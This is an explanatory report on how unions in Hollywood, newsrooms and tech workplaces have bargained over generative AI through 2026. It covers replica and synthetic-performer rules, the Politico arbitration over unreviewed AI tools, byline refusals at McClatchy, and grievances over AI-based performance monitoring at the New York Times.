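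It is hard to say how much of this the strikes achieved. The evidence is fairly strong for the writers' strike, because the studios went from offering annual meetings in May 2023 to accepting enforceable rules in September. But the Directors Guild of America (DGA) settled in June 2023 without a strike, and its contract also established that generative AI is not a person and cannot take over members' duties. The directors were bargaining while the writers were out, so they may have benefited from a strike they did not join. SAG-AFTRA later won consent rules for replicas in commercials without stopping work, which Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues (2025), in *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect*, call a rare outcome for recent entertainment bargaining. Such terms are presumably easier to win once another group of employers has accepted them.

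### Notice without payment for writers in 2026

The writers' priority in 2026 was health insurance. Their health fund's in-network costs had grown by 13 per cent a year since 2019, while the number of jobs had shrunk. The companies agreed to contribute a projected $280 million in new money. The WGA accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one, though the companies had wanted five years. It tells members that its negotiators agreed to the longer term to get the health money. Most minimum fees rise by 1.5 per cent in the first year and 3 per cent in each of the next three, compared with 5, 4 and 3.5 per cent under the 2023 contract.

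The main addition on AI in the 2026 deal concerns licensing. Until then the guild had mostly complained about technology companies taking scripts without permission. In December 2024 it asked the heads of seven entertainment companies, including Disney and Netflix, to put a stop to this, and according to Written By's *Guild Stays on Top of AI Developments* it urged the studios to "come off the sidelines". The 2026 clause instead covers cases where the studios themselves sell access. A company that licenses scripts, or films and programmes based on them, to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, according to the WGA summary of the deal.

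The clause doesn't oblige the company to pay, although writers had sought payment. It does help the guild learn that a licence exists, and the guild could hardly claim a share of the licence, or argue in arbitration that it breaches the contract, without knowing about it. If the guild requests talks, the company must hold them, but it can refuse every proposal. The guild's remaining leverage would be a legal claim, bad publicity or the next round of bargaining in 2030.

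Actors received a similar clause with narrower conditions, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The producer has to notify SAG-AFTRA only if an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and uses the performances to train a commercially available system open to the public. A studio could apparently train a private model on its own films, or license them to a sister company, without telling the union.

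### How the actors closed gaps in the replica rules

The actors' 2026 contract also runs for four years, with pay rises of 3 per cent a year. Several of its AI terms repair specific weaknesses in the 2023 rules on digital replicas:

| 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
| --- | --- |
| The main replica rules applied if the performer took part physically, for example in a scan | They also apply to replicas made from the film's ordinary footage |
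| No consent for changes that left a scene substantially as "scripted" | "Scripted" refers only to a script the performer had received by the last day they performed the scene |
| Pay for replicas from outside the production was open to negotiation | At least the day performer's minimum, plus residuals where a live actor would get them |
| No consent for using a replica to dub a performance into another language | Consent required for films that start shooting from 1 July 2027 |

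The change to the first rule is probably the most important. As the technology improved, studios no longer needed to scan actors in a booth to copy them, so a rule that required actors to physically take part would have covered fewer and fewer replicas. The change to the second rule prevents a producer from writing a new line after the shoot, calling it part of the script and having the replica speak it without permission.

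Producers also may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. If they sell a replica, they remain responsible for how the buyer treats it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations in writing. Another new term looks weaker because producers must have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone but do not have to disclose it automatically.

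### The test for synthetic performers

Synthetic performers had become far more contentious since 2023, partly because Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", caused an uproar in Hollywood when it appeared in 2025. In the 2026 contract, producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.

Suppose a producer wants an AI-generated character to play a hotel receptionist in a thriller. The contract's definition covers a character that gives the clear impression of being a real person, is not recognisable as anyone in particular, and does not have a human voice actor. A receptionist with a generated face and a real actor's voice would therefore seem to fall outside it, as would a talking dragon, which is not a human role. If the receptionist is entirely synthetic, the producer has to notify SAG-AFTRA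 and bargain over the plan on a fixed schedule. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take roughly a month, which the producer would have to fit in before booking sets and crew.

During this process the producer must show that the synthetic receptionist adds significant value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica of one. The comparison with a replica makes some familiar arguments much weaker. For example, a fall from a tenth-floor window may be too dangerous for a live actor, but a replica of a consenting, paid actor could perform it. Crabtree-Ireland sees "very little distinction" between what the two technologies can do, so he thinks the comparison rules out many uses. Producers might have a better case when the character is artificial within the story, which he mentions as one of the reasons they give.

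If the two sides cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that exceed what a human actor would have earned in the role. However, the talent agents' summary mentions no veto, so a studio willing to risk damages could probably release the film and argue about it afterwards.

Much therefore depends on how an arbitrator interprets "significant additional value", which the two sides did not define, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. The value has to be "to the motion picture", which suggests that lower wage costs should not count. But a producer could reply that the money saved on one role paid for improvements elsewhere in the film. The first few arbitration decisions may matter more than the contract's wording.

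People in the industry had expected SAG-AFTRA to propose something simpler, a fee they called the "Tilly Tax". Any production that used a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that studios would not accept this, because they were not yet using synthetic performers and do not like to write rules for a technology before its use is established. The same reluctance had contributed to the deadlock over AI in 2023. TheWrap indicates that a similar fee will apply to commercials.

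A fee would have been easier to enforce than the test, which requires someone to judge artistic value, but it would have let studios replace as many actors as they liked as long as they paid. The test could stop some replacements, though a producer who passes it may be able to negotiate a payment lower than the fee. Neither the fee nor the test is quite the same for an individual actor as getting the part, since the fee would have gone to a fund.

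Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, thinks the process will let both sides work out rules on real projects and write more concrete terms into the next contract. But that contract is not due until July 2030, and synthetic performers could improve a great deal by then. Crabtree-Ireland argues that the lack of a definition favours actors because companies risk an arbitrator disagreeing with them. "That uncertainty is itself a deterrent," he told TheWrap. This is plausible for a cautious studio with a large release at stake, but uncertainty might be less of a deterrent to a studio that expected to save money on dozens of small roles and lose only an occasional case.

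### How members voted

All four contracts passed easily, but far fewer people voted in 2026:

| Contract | In favour | Votes cast | Expires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writers, 2023 | 99% | About 9,000 | May 2026 |
| Actors, 2023 | 78% | 38% of eligible members | June 2026 |
| Writers, 2026 | 90% | 4,738 of over 11,000 members | May 2030 |
| Actors, 2026 | 91% | 19% of eligible members | June 2030 |

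Writers ratified their contract by 4,282 votes to 456, the WGA (2026) announced in April. Screen Daily compared the turnout with that of 2023, when members had just spent 148 days on strike. Actors ratified theirs in June, on a turnout that TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* puts at 19.25 per cent. Fewer than 18 per cent of eligible actors therefore voted in favour, compared with about 30 per cent in 2023. The share who voted against fell more steeply, from about 8 per cent to under 2 per cent.

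Low turnout may mean that members were content, or that they saw no alternative. Dalton (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA approves a four-year contract with studios and streamers*, describes the actors' negotiations as free of drama and says ratification was widely expected, which gave people less reason to vote. It is also hard to infer members' views on AI from the results, because they had to accept or reject the whole contract. A writer who voted no might have objected to the new health premiums or the higher earnings required for coverage.

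In 2023 Justine Bateman, an actor and film-maker who had advised SAG-AFTRA on AI, urged members to reject the contract because its AI terms permitted synthetic performers at all. Some actors still wanted an outright ban in 2026, according to Welk, in *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*. Others feared that widespread use of replicas and synthetic performers would leave too few jobs for working-class actors. Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged this fear was genuine but said the new rules would keep synthetics "the exception in our industry instead of the rule".

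The union probably could not have won a ban. TheWrap considers one impossible for any union to negotiate because studios are already experimenting so much with AI. But the critics are right that a contract that sets conditions for using synthetic performers also accepts that studios may use them. Whether this was a mistake depends largely on what the studios would have done without the contract, and in 2023 they had no obligation even to tell the union when they used synthetic performers.

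The Directors Guild was the last of the three to bargain in 2026. It opened talks on 11 May, with AI protections expected to be among the issues, and has published an agreement for the term that began on 1 July.

### Performers in Britain

Equity, the British performers' union, has tried a more limited form of refusal. In December 2025 it asked members who work in film and television whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure adequate protections against AI. Ninety-nine per cent of those who voted said yes, on a turnout of about 75 per cent. They objected to scans without rules about later use, and most would presumably agree to be scanned under a satisfactory contract.

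Equity's ballot was indicative, so it did not commit members to refuse scanning, and anyone who refused because of it would have lacked the legal protection that follows a formal ballot for industrial action. Equity held the vote to put pressure on Pact, the trade association of British independent producers, during negotiations over AI terms. The threat to refuse was credible because scanning needs the actor's cooperation and a refusal could disrupt a production without a full strike. It will become less credible as producers learn to build replicas from ordinary footage, as they already can in Hollywood.

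## Can a union contract make a newsroom withdraw an AI tool?

American journalists have no equivalent of Hollywood's industry-wide contracts. They bargain with one company, or sometimes for one newspaper, at a time, so the rules on AI differ between newsrooms. Most journalists have no union and therefore no negotiated rules on AI. The NewsGuild, the largest union in the field, represents 27,000 journalists. Its members object mainly to publishers that release AI text no editor has checked, put reporters' names on it, or use it to replace staff. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) describes a list of demands in which the union accepts AI for "assistance, not for original work creation".

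At least one newsroom has withdrawn AI tools after a union enforced its contract. In May 2026, the political news company Politico agreed to shut down one AI product and never to revive another, although the contract did not ban either of them.

### The Politico arbitration

The PEN Guild, a NewsGuild unit at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. According to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract's AI article requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI it uses in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

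The first disputed tool, Live Summaries, generated coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. Politico displayed the text prominently on its homepage without human editing. According to The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), one summary misattributed political actions and used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars. The union said the company quietly removed the errors instead of following its usual corrections procedure.

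The second tool, the Capitol AI Report-Builder, launched in March 2025 for subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's professional service. It produced 500-word policy reports with headlines and citations to Politico journalists' articles, and again no editor reviewed them. Some reports described Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law. Others contained made-up lobbying causes for nonexistent groups.

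Most of what is known about Politico's defence comes from its opponents. In *AI in Court* (Reiber 2025), an openly pro-union article, workers recalled the company saying that the summaries "were just transcripts" and could not affect reporters' jobs, because reporters do not transcribe things. Politico also argued that tools from its technology and business departments fell outside the journalists' contract. This argument deserved an answer, since publishers sell many things their journalists have no part in making. But if the arbitrator had accepted it, Politico could have avoided the contract's AI article any time by asking another department to build the tool.

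The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had given neither notice nor a chance to bargain over either tool, and that it had published the output of both without the human oversight the contract required. He wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human work for accuracy and reliability. Most of the public detail about the ruling comes from the union. Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and that the company "must adapt quickly" to changes in the media.

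Even a flawless summary would have breached the notice clause, because nobody had told the union it was coming. The errors mattered for the oversight clause, but unions may now find it harder to present such errors as evidence, because AI systems make fewer of them. Dates can show whether a company gave 60 days' notice, although the company can still argue that a tool does not affect job duties enough to require notice.

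Politico could probably have launched both products if it had given notice, bargained in good faith and had editors check the output. Ariel Wittenberg, who chairs the PEN Guild, said before the hearing that its members were "not anti-AI".

The ruling did not decide what should happen to the tools, and the two sides spent months negotiating a remedy. In the end, the company promised that neither product would be available again, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Politico may have concluded that the Report-Builder was not worth keeping, since a tool that writes reports on demand is much less appealing if an editor has to read each one first.

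The process took about 21 months, from the union's first grievance in August 2024 to the agreement, and Politico launched the Report-Builder while the dispute over the summaries continued. The union calls the ruling a landmark, and other unions will cite it, but it interprets one company's contract and arbitrators elsewhere do not have to follow it.

### Whose name goes on a rewritten story

McClatchy, which owns about 30 newspapers, began rolling out a tool called the Content Scaling Agent in early 2026. It uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to repackage reporters' stories at different lengths and for different audiences. The company says the tool saves time, but the NewsGuild says reporters and editors lose time correcting the errors it introduces.

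Some staff were already suspicious. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) describes an earlier test at the Tacoma News Tribune, where AI reworked a light story about a golden retriever that rode in a motorcycle sidecar. The original made clear that the dog lived in nearby Gig Harbor, while the AI version was written for a general internet audience. The reporters learned of the experiment only after the paper had published the new version.

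By April 2026, McClatchy newspapers differed in whom they credited for stories rewritten with AI. The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which had no union, credited the reporting to the journalist by name and added that the story was "produced with AI assistance". At the Sacramento Bee, whose union had ratified a contract with AI provisions in February, reporters withheld their names and the paper credited an editor or "The Sacramento Bee staff". Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, had said that the company would use reporters' bylines on AI-generated content unless a union contract prohibited it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). Reporters who attended a training session recalled that Vetter defended this as giving them credit for their "blood, sweat, and tears".

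Withholding a byline is a mild form of refusal. The reporter keeps working and earning, and the newspaper can still run the story, but the publisher loses the credibility of a name that readers and sources know. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the Bee, has interviewed many families of people killed in traffic, and now has to explain to them that her employer might feed their story to a chatbot. "We don't want it to be done in our name, literally," she told the magazine.

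Withholding bylines can hurt the reporters who do it. Staff at the Idaho Statesman worried that those who kept their names off AI versions would fall behind in page views, which their managers track. Julie K. Brown, whose reporting exposed Jeffrey Epstein's abuse of young women, has refused to let the Miami Herald put her name on AI summaries, but most reporters are in a weaker position to defy an employer. A contract can protect them by barring the company from penalising anyone for withholding a byline.

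The refusals also helped start a new union. The NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI* recounts that the Centre Daily Times first published AI posts under a generic byline, then switched to real reporters' names in February. In late April, a few of its journalists read that colleagues at other McClatchy papers were refusing, and within two weeks all seven had signed union cards. McClatchy recognised the union in June. By August the journalists had a contract that lets them withhold bylines from AI-assisted stories without penalty and requires at least 30 days' notice of major technological changes, according to The NewsGuild's *Centre Daily Times journalists of Central Pennsylvania win first contract*. They credited unions at other McClatchy papers, which had already fought for similar terms, with making this possible.

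None of this led McClatchy to withdraw the tool. By April, unions at several papers, including the Miami Herald and the Kansas City Star, had filed grievances similar to Politico's, alleging that McClatchy had introduced the tool without the advance notice their contracts require.

McClatchy makes AI policy for the whole company but won't bargain with its newsroom unions as a single coalition, so the unions have to fight over the same wording repeatedly. In the Pacific Northwest, they proposed that any content "created by Generative AI" must have human direction and editorial review. McClatchy crossed the sentence out and suggested "substantially created" instead. The company could then have argued that a reporter had substantially created a story that Claude only shortened, so nobody needed to review the shortened version.

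Workers at five newspapers in Washington and Idaho held a one-day strike in May 2026. In June they ratified a three-year contract under which AI may not do union members' work "without direct oversight from union journalists", according to The Stand's *Workers at five PNW newspapers ratify contract* (2026). The contract also bans mandatory production quotas in performance reviews. The company had moved a long way from its position in January, but bargaining had already lasted more than a year, so it is hard to tell how much the strike contributed.

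### Should a contract fix rules for a changing technology?

At other newsrooms, the main dispute has been whether the contract should cover AI at all. About 150 staff at ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, went on strike for 24 hours on 8 April 2026, after more than two years of negotiating their first contract. Columbia Journalism Review calls the strike the first that a union at a major news organisation had authorised partly over AI. The union also wanted higher pay, seniority rules for layoffs and protection from dismissal without good reason.

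The ProPublica union wanted a say in how, why and when the company introduced new AI tools, Poynter (2026) reports. It also wanted members to be able to decline a tool without punishment if they believed in good faith that it would cause factual errors, slow their work or break the company's own ethical guidelines. Staff said that management had also refused to limit the replacement of jobs with AI, according to TheWrap's *ProPublica Union Launches 24-Hour Walkout After AI Talks Stymie Contract Negotiations*.

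ProPublica had published its own principles on AI in March. Managers said they had sent the principles to the union first and received no meaningful edits. The union said it never had a chance to bargain over them, and it filed an unfair labor practice charge two days before the strike.

Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told Columbia Journalism Review that the company was wary of making commitments in a multi-year contract because it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up". Managers at the New York Times made much the same argument. The paper's editorial principles already forbid newsroom use of generative AI without human guidance and review, but the company was reluctant to write that rule into a contract.

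This argument has some force. Contracts commonly run for three or four years, and neither side can change one before it expires without the other's agreement. Rules that assume a particular technique can also become outdated, as the actors' 2023 rules did when studios no longer needed to scan people to copy them. Union negotiators for the Northwest papers wanted McClatchy to rule out deepfakes, but worried that a badly worded ban would also prohibit a simulated flood or a reconstructed crime scene.

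The unions reply that a policy outside the contract gives flexibility only to the employer. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer at the Idaho Statesman and an officer of its union, said of the Miami Herald's AI policy that it was "not necessarily terrible", but "they can change it anytime they like". A union that waits may also find that others have already set the terms. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, expects that if early contracts give staff no say over AI tools, that will quickly become the industry standard.

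The Politico clause is good evidence for the unions on this point. It required notice and review without listing approved or forbidden products, and it worked against a report generator that the company launched after the contract took effect. So the flexibility argument is much stronger against detailed bans than against rules about procedure. At the Times, the two sides already agree, at least in principle, that a person should check AI text. Moving that rule from company policy into the contract would let an arbitrator, rather than management, decide whether the company had followed it.

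ProPublica's staff ratified a four-year contract on 31 July. It requires the company to maintain an AI policy that commits it to transparency and to human involvement in implementing AI tools, and creates an AI committee that includes union members, according to The NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition*. The union's list of highlights doesn't include a right to refuse a tool or a ban on layoffs because of AI, though anyone laid off gets priority for job openings for 14 months. Management seems to have kept most of the flexibility it wanted, but it can no longer simply drop the policy.

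The New York Times Guild has asked for more. (The paper's software staff have a separate union, the Times Tech Guild, with its own dispute over monitoring.) The journalists want a share of the money the company earns by licensing their work, disclosure of AI use, human oversight, and the right to remove their names if someone used AI on a piece without their knowledge. At a session on 27 April, management rejected or altered most of these proposals, but offered not to make digital replicas of reporters without their consent. That month, the guild called the Times' standards "woefully inadequate" after the paper published a book review that its author had plagiarised with the help of AI. The dispute was still open on 17 September, when members handed out fliers to guests arriving at the company's 175th anniversary gala (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*).

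At the Seattle Times, the union and the company disagree about which jobs the contract should protect. The company has agreed that AI will not interview sources or write stories. That concession leaves out copy editors and photographers, among others, so union members who picketed the company's offices on 30 September wanted a guarantee that AI would not replace any newsroom job, according to Kaste (2026), in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*. Copy editors and photographers have good reason to worry, because a publisher can use AI to correct text or generate pictures without letting it write articles.

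Journalists at three small papers in Skagit County, Washington, went on strike for three days at the end of July and were ready to walk out again indefinitely. On 4 September they voted unanimously for a two-year contract. It requires their employer, Adams MultiMedia, to tell them when it changes its rules on AI and to negotiate over the effects if they ask, but the company can still change the rules whenever it likes. Cameron Martinez, a reporter at the Skagit Valley Herald, called the AI terms a good compromise but "not like the real solid ruling that I was hoping for", according to the Salish Current's *Skagit News Workers settle for deal* (2026). The union plans to tell the public if AI-generated content appears in the papers, which could reduce readers' trust in the company even if the content breaks no rule.

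### How much protection each clause gives

Newsroom unions have won or demanded seven main kinds of clause:

| Clause | Example | What the employer can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Politico, 60 days; Centre Daily Times, 30 days | Introduce the tool once the period is over |
| Bargaining over effects | Skagit papers | Go ahead after negotiating over the consequences |
| Human review | Politico; McClatchy's Northwest papers | Publish AI text that a person has checked |
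| Bylines | Centre Daily Times | Publish the AI version without the reporter's name |
| Likeness | Offered by New York Times managers | Use AI that imitates no particular employee |
| Share of licensing income | Demanded by the New York Times Guild | License the work, as long as it pays |
| Protection from layoffs | Ziff Davis; McClatchy's Northwest papers | Cut jobs for other reasons |

A notice clause is the easiest to enforce, but on its own it only gives the union time to object, ask questions or organise a protest before the tool becomes routine. Bargaining over a tool's effects adds a duty to negotiate but gives the union no veto. In April, staff at EdSource, a non-profit that covers education in California, demanded a rule that the union must approve generative AI tools before the newsroom can use them. That veto would be stronger than anything in the Politico contract.

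Requiring human review does more to limit what the company can publish, and it can make a tool too expensive to be worth keeping. The strength of the requirement depends on who reviews the output and how thoroughly. An editor who has to approve 60 AI summaries in a shift may satisfy a loosely worded clause while catching few errors. The requirement at the Northwest papers for direct oversight by union journalists is stricter, because the company cannot assign the task to a manager.

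A byline clause gives each reporter a firm right over a small matter. A likeness clause is similarly firm, and probably easy for a newspaper to grant if it has no plans to make digital replicas of its staff. A share of licensing income could be worth a significant amount, since publishers sell access to their archives. Politico's owner, Axel Springer, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in December 2023. But a share of that income would not restrict any tool in the journalists' own newsroom.

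Protection from layoffs, if it works, is worth the most to members. In July 2024, staff at Mashable, PC Mag and Lifehacker negotiated a contract with their owner, Ziff Davis, that bars the company from laying off any union member or cutting anyone's base salary because of generative AI. Nieman Lab reported these terms before the vote to ratify the contract. It seems a company could still shrink its newsroom under such terms by not replacing people who leave. The New Republic's contract closes this gap by barring the magazine from filling vacant union positions with AI, according to MediaPost's *'The New Republic' Staff Approves 3-Year Contract*.

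With all such clauses, it is hard to prove why someone lost a job. On 10 September 2026, about ten weeks after the Northwest papers announced their ban on AI replacing staff, McClatchy laid off more than 90 union members at 17 publications. They made up about 40 per cent of its NewsGuild workforce, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reported that the Idaho Statesman, which the new contract covers, lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. An executive told staff that the company was investing in journalism that was "difficult to replicate".

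In November McClatchy's executives outlined an AI-focused restructuring called Project Catalyst, which includes four new AI-driven websites. They also told staff that paid digital subscriptions had fallen by 17 per cent in a year and unique visitors by 39 per cent, according to *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A union that challenged the layoffs would have to persuade an arbitrator that AI had replaced its members. The company could answer that it had lost readers, or that it had moved money from local news to a different business, and either might be true.

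The review clause may be harder for McClatchy to get around than the ban on replacing staff. Only nine people remain at the Statesman, and the contract bars AI from doing the work of those who left unless a union journalist directly oversees it.

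## What have unions of software and game workers obtained?

Software and game developers have fewer contract terms on AI than journalists or actors, mainly because few of them have a contract. The main exceptions work for the University of California, the New York Times and Microsoft's game studios. These groups object to managers who introduce AI without asking them, use it to judge their work or treat it as a reason to cut staff, but none of them wants to get rid of AI.

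All three groups belong to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union with roots in the telephone industry. In January 2020, the CWA launched the Campaign to Organize Digital Employees (CODE-CWA), which had brought in over 7,000 technology and game workers by 2026. The campaign is still growing. Staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, won a union in September 2026. In November, 80 of the Internet Archive's 124 US employees backed forming a union and asked for voluntary recognition.

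### How 2,100 university staff joined a union that already had a contract

On 21 May 2026, about 2,100 IT staff at the University of California asked the state's labour board to let them join University Professional and Technical Employees (UPTE), a CWA local. They included programmers, database administrators, systems analysts and instructional designers, according to UPTE's *2,100 UC tech workers launch the largest tech organizing drive*. UPTE already represented the university's systems administrators and support analysts, so people who worked side by side could have quite different pay and protections.

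In Jacobin's *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (2026), Max Belasco, one of the organisers, recalls that UCLA asked him to apply for a new job title. UCLA called this a promotion, but it took him out of the union's bargaining unit. Colleagues who stayed in the unit caught up with his pay within a year, and he paid more for health insurance.

Such comparisons helped the organisers make their case. In *Join the TECH UNION at UC*, UPTE tells prospective members that the technical staff it represents received raises of 45 per cent between 2018 and 2026, against 27 per cent for the average non-union employee. The union seems to have added the annual raises together. Compounded, the raises it lists come to about 53 and 30 per cent. These figures exclude any extra raises that individual campuses gave non-union staff, so the true gap may be smaller.

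The campaign took over a year. Hundreds of workers contacted colleagues through video calls, Microsoft Teams and email, and knocked on remote workers' doors. *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* (Belasco, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of respondents to a workplace survey said the university had asked them to take on extra work because of staff shortages, and only 22 per cent felt secure in their jobs. Some feared that the university would use AI instead of filling vacancies. Union organisers sent out the survey, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer, but the organisers learned from it what to talk about.

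About 96 per cent of the University of California IT employees who voted chose to join UPTE, according to Brumer (2026), in *IT employees across UC vote to join UPTE-CWA 9119 union*. The union seems to have held this vote itself, rather than the labour board, because UPTE says it built majority support and then petitioned the board.

Sources give the size of the new union as either 2,100, which counts only the newcomers, or 8,400, which is the whole bargaining unit after they join. Bansal uses the lower figure. Belasco describes all 8,400 as IT employees, but UPTE refers to a "technical employees" unit, which could include some people in other technical jobs.

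By either count, the group is larger than the Times Tech Guild, which has about 700 members. Merchant (2026) names the Guild as the previous record holder in *They just formed the biggest tech worker union in the US*. But if everyone in the university's unit counts as a tech worker, that unit was already about nine times the size of the Guild before anyone new joined. The record therefore depends partly on whether people count the university's IT staff as part of the tech industry.

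In late May the university said the labour board was still reviewing which unit the newcomers belonged in and whether other unions had a claim to some of them. UPTE has notified more senior business and data systems analysts that its contract now covers them.

### What public employment made easier

The National Labor Relations Act does not cover state universities. California has its own law for them, which the Public Employment Relations Board enforces. The board's rules let a union add job titles to a unit it already represents. *PERB Order No. Ad-527-H* (Paulson, 2025) explains that the union has to prove majority support only if the added workers would enlarge the unit by at least 10 per cent. The 2,100 workers would enlarge UPTE's unit by about a third, so the union had to prove majority support.

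Smaller groups can join an existing bargaining unit without proof of support. In 2017 the California Public Employment Relations Board let UPTE add systems administrators this way, over the university's objections. Additions like this helped UPTE build a large technical membership before the 2026 campaign. But in 2025 the board dismissed four UPTE petitions to add staff to its healthcare unit, because a rival union wanted to represent the same people and UPTE had not shown that 30 per cent of them supported UPTE.

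The existing contract probably helped more than the board's rules. A new union normally has to negotiate its first contract, and the employer has little reason to hurry. Staff at MissionWired, a digital agency that works for non-profits and Democratic campaigns, spent over two years bargaining for theirs, according to CWA's *MissionWired Members Ratify First Contract and Win AI Protections*. The university's IT staff instead join a contract that runs until 2028, with raises already agreed.

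Private companies could also extend a contract to new groups, but very few have a technical bargaining unit to extend. UPTE sees its campaign as a model for about 480,000 computer and mathematical employees at public institutions nationwide. The model won't work in states that don't let public employers bargain with unions. Programmers at Google or Meta also have no existing contract to join.

### Job protection that does not depend on AI

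The university's contract protects employees from layoffs, whatever the reason. Before laying someone off, the university must offer them the first vacant job they are qualified for, Merchant reports. Layoffs go by seniority, and laid-off employees have rehire rights for up to three years. UPTE also says the university cannot replace employees with contractors.

These terms avoid the problem of proof that McClatchy's journalists face, because a laid-off database administrator at the university can claim a vacancy without showing that AI caused the layoff. But the right is less useful if there are few vacancies, as there would be if the university used AI to avoid hiring.

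The contract's provisions on AI are weaker than some accounts suggest. Merchant writes that it includes the right to bargain over new AI tools, but the summary in UPTE's *Learn more about our contract with the University of California* lists no AI clause. UPTE's notice to newly represented analysts refers to a right to bargain over "other changes not covered in the contract". The right to negotiate over AI therefore seems to come from the university's general duty to bargain over working conditions. That right is useful, but the union may have to argue over which tools it covers.

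The *Staff Contract Highlights* of UAW 4811, another union at the university, include a more specific rule, which bars the university from using new technology such as AI to replace staff members' professional judgment. This might stop a manager from letting software decide which students get help, for example, but it would not necessarily stop the university from employing fewer people to make those decisions.

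### Monitoring at the New York Times

The New York Times Tech Guild, which represents software engineers, designers, product managers and data analysts, won its first contract in December 2024 after an eight-day strike. According to the NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*, the contract set up a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence", and the committee must meet twice a year if the union asks. Management has to attend but doesn't have to agree to anything.

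On 21 May 2026, the guild's parent union filed two grievances and an unfair labor practice charge on its behalf. The grievances concern two tools and allege that the company used AI programs to monitor members' performance without notifying the union. Sato's *The AI fight brewing inside The New York Times* describes the tools in detail.

One of them, DX, measures engineers' output, efficiency and use of generative AI. Ben Harnett, a software engineer who chairs the guild's AI committee, says managers introduced it to improve developers' experience and to measure the company as a whole. In the months before the grievances, managers began applying its benchmarks to individuals. They have told people in disciplinary meetings that they completed only one pull request (a proposed code change) a week, 25 per cent below an industry standard. Harnett calls this a "de facto quota".

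The number of pull requests is a poor measure of one person's work. An engineer who spends a week tracing a serious fault may fix it with a single small pull request, while a colleague who splits a routine update into five gets credit for all five. Engineers who know that managers count pull requests have a good reason to split up their work. Harnett similarly objects to counting how often people use AI, which he thinks would distract them "from actually doing a good job".

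The other tool, Glean, lets employees search the company's internal wikis, documents, code repositories and emails. The guild worries that a manager could ask it about one person's contributions and get an answer based on draft documents and stray comments. The guild also suspects that managers used Glean to write recent disciplinary notices, but its evidence, the notices' style and format, is thin. Its case on DX looks stronger because, by its account, managers cited the figures directly to employees.

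The union says the company broke contract terms on privacy and monitoring, job descriptions, notice, and bargaining. An arbitrator might have to decide whether a company must give notice again when it puts a familiar tool to a new use. If no new notice is required, an employer could introduce software for a harmless purpose and later use it to grade staff. The guild's contract also requires just cause (a good reason) for discipline, so an engineer disciplined over a low count could challenge the punishment even if DX itself was allowed.

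The unfair labor practice charge concerns three requests, made on 26 March, 22 April and 6 May, in which the union asked how the company used AI, how it planned to use it, and how this would affect employees. NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026) says that the company refused to respond to all three, although federal law requires employers to provide information that a union needs to bargain or enforce a contract. Without this information, the guild has to rely largely on what members hear in meetings. The journalists' union at the Times filed a similar charge.

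The company disputed the union's account and told Sato that it would answer the grievances through its "normal contractual process". It also said it would reply to the information request in due course, as it had with more than 80 others from the guild in recent years. A slow reply can still break the law, but it is easier to defend than a refusal. No ruling or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026, though the Politico dispute took much longer.

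Harnett says the guild does not want to ban AI. Its members mainly object to being monitored and graded by software, so they would have most of the same objections to both tools even if neither contained generative AI.

### The neutrality agreement at Microsoft's studios

CODE-CWA has organised about 4,000 workers at Microsoft, mostly in its game studios. Much of this organising followed a neutrality agreement that CWA and Microsoft signed in June 2022. Microsoft promised not to campaign against the union, let organisers meet workers on company property, and gave workers ways to win recognition without an NLRB election. At the time, Microsoft was seeking regulators' approval to buy the game publisher Activision Blizzard, so it had its own reasons to be on good terms with a large union.

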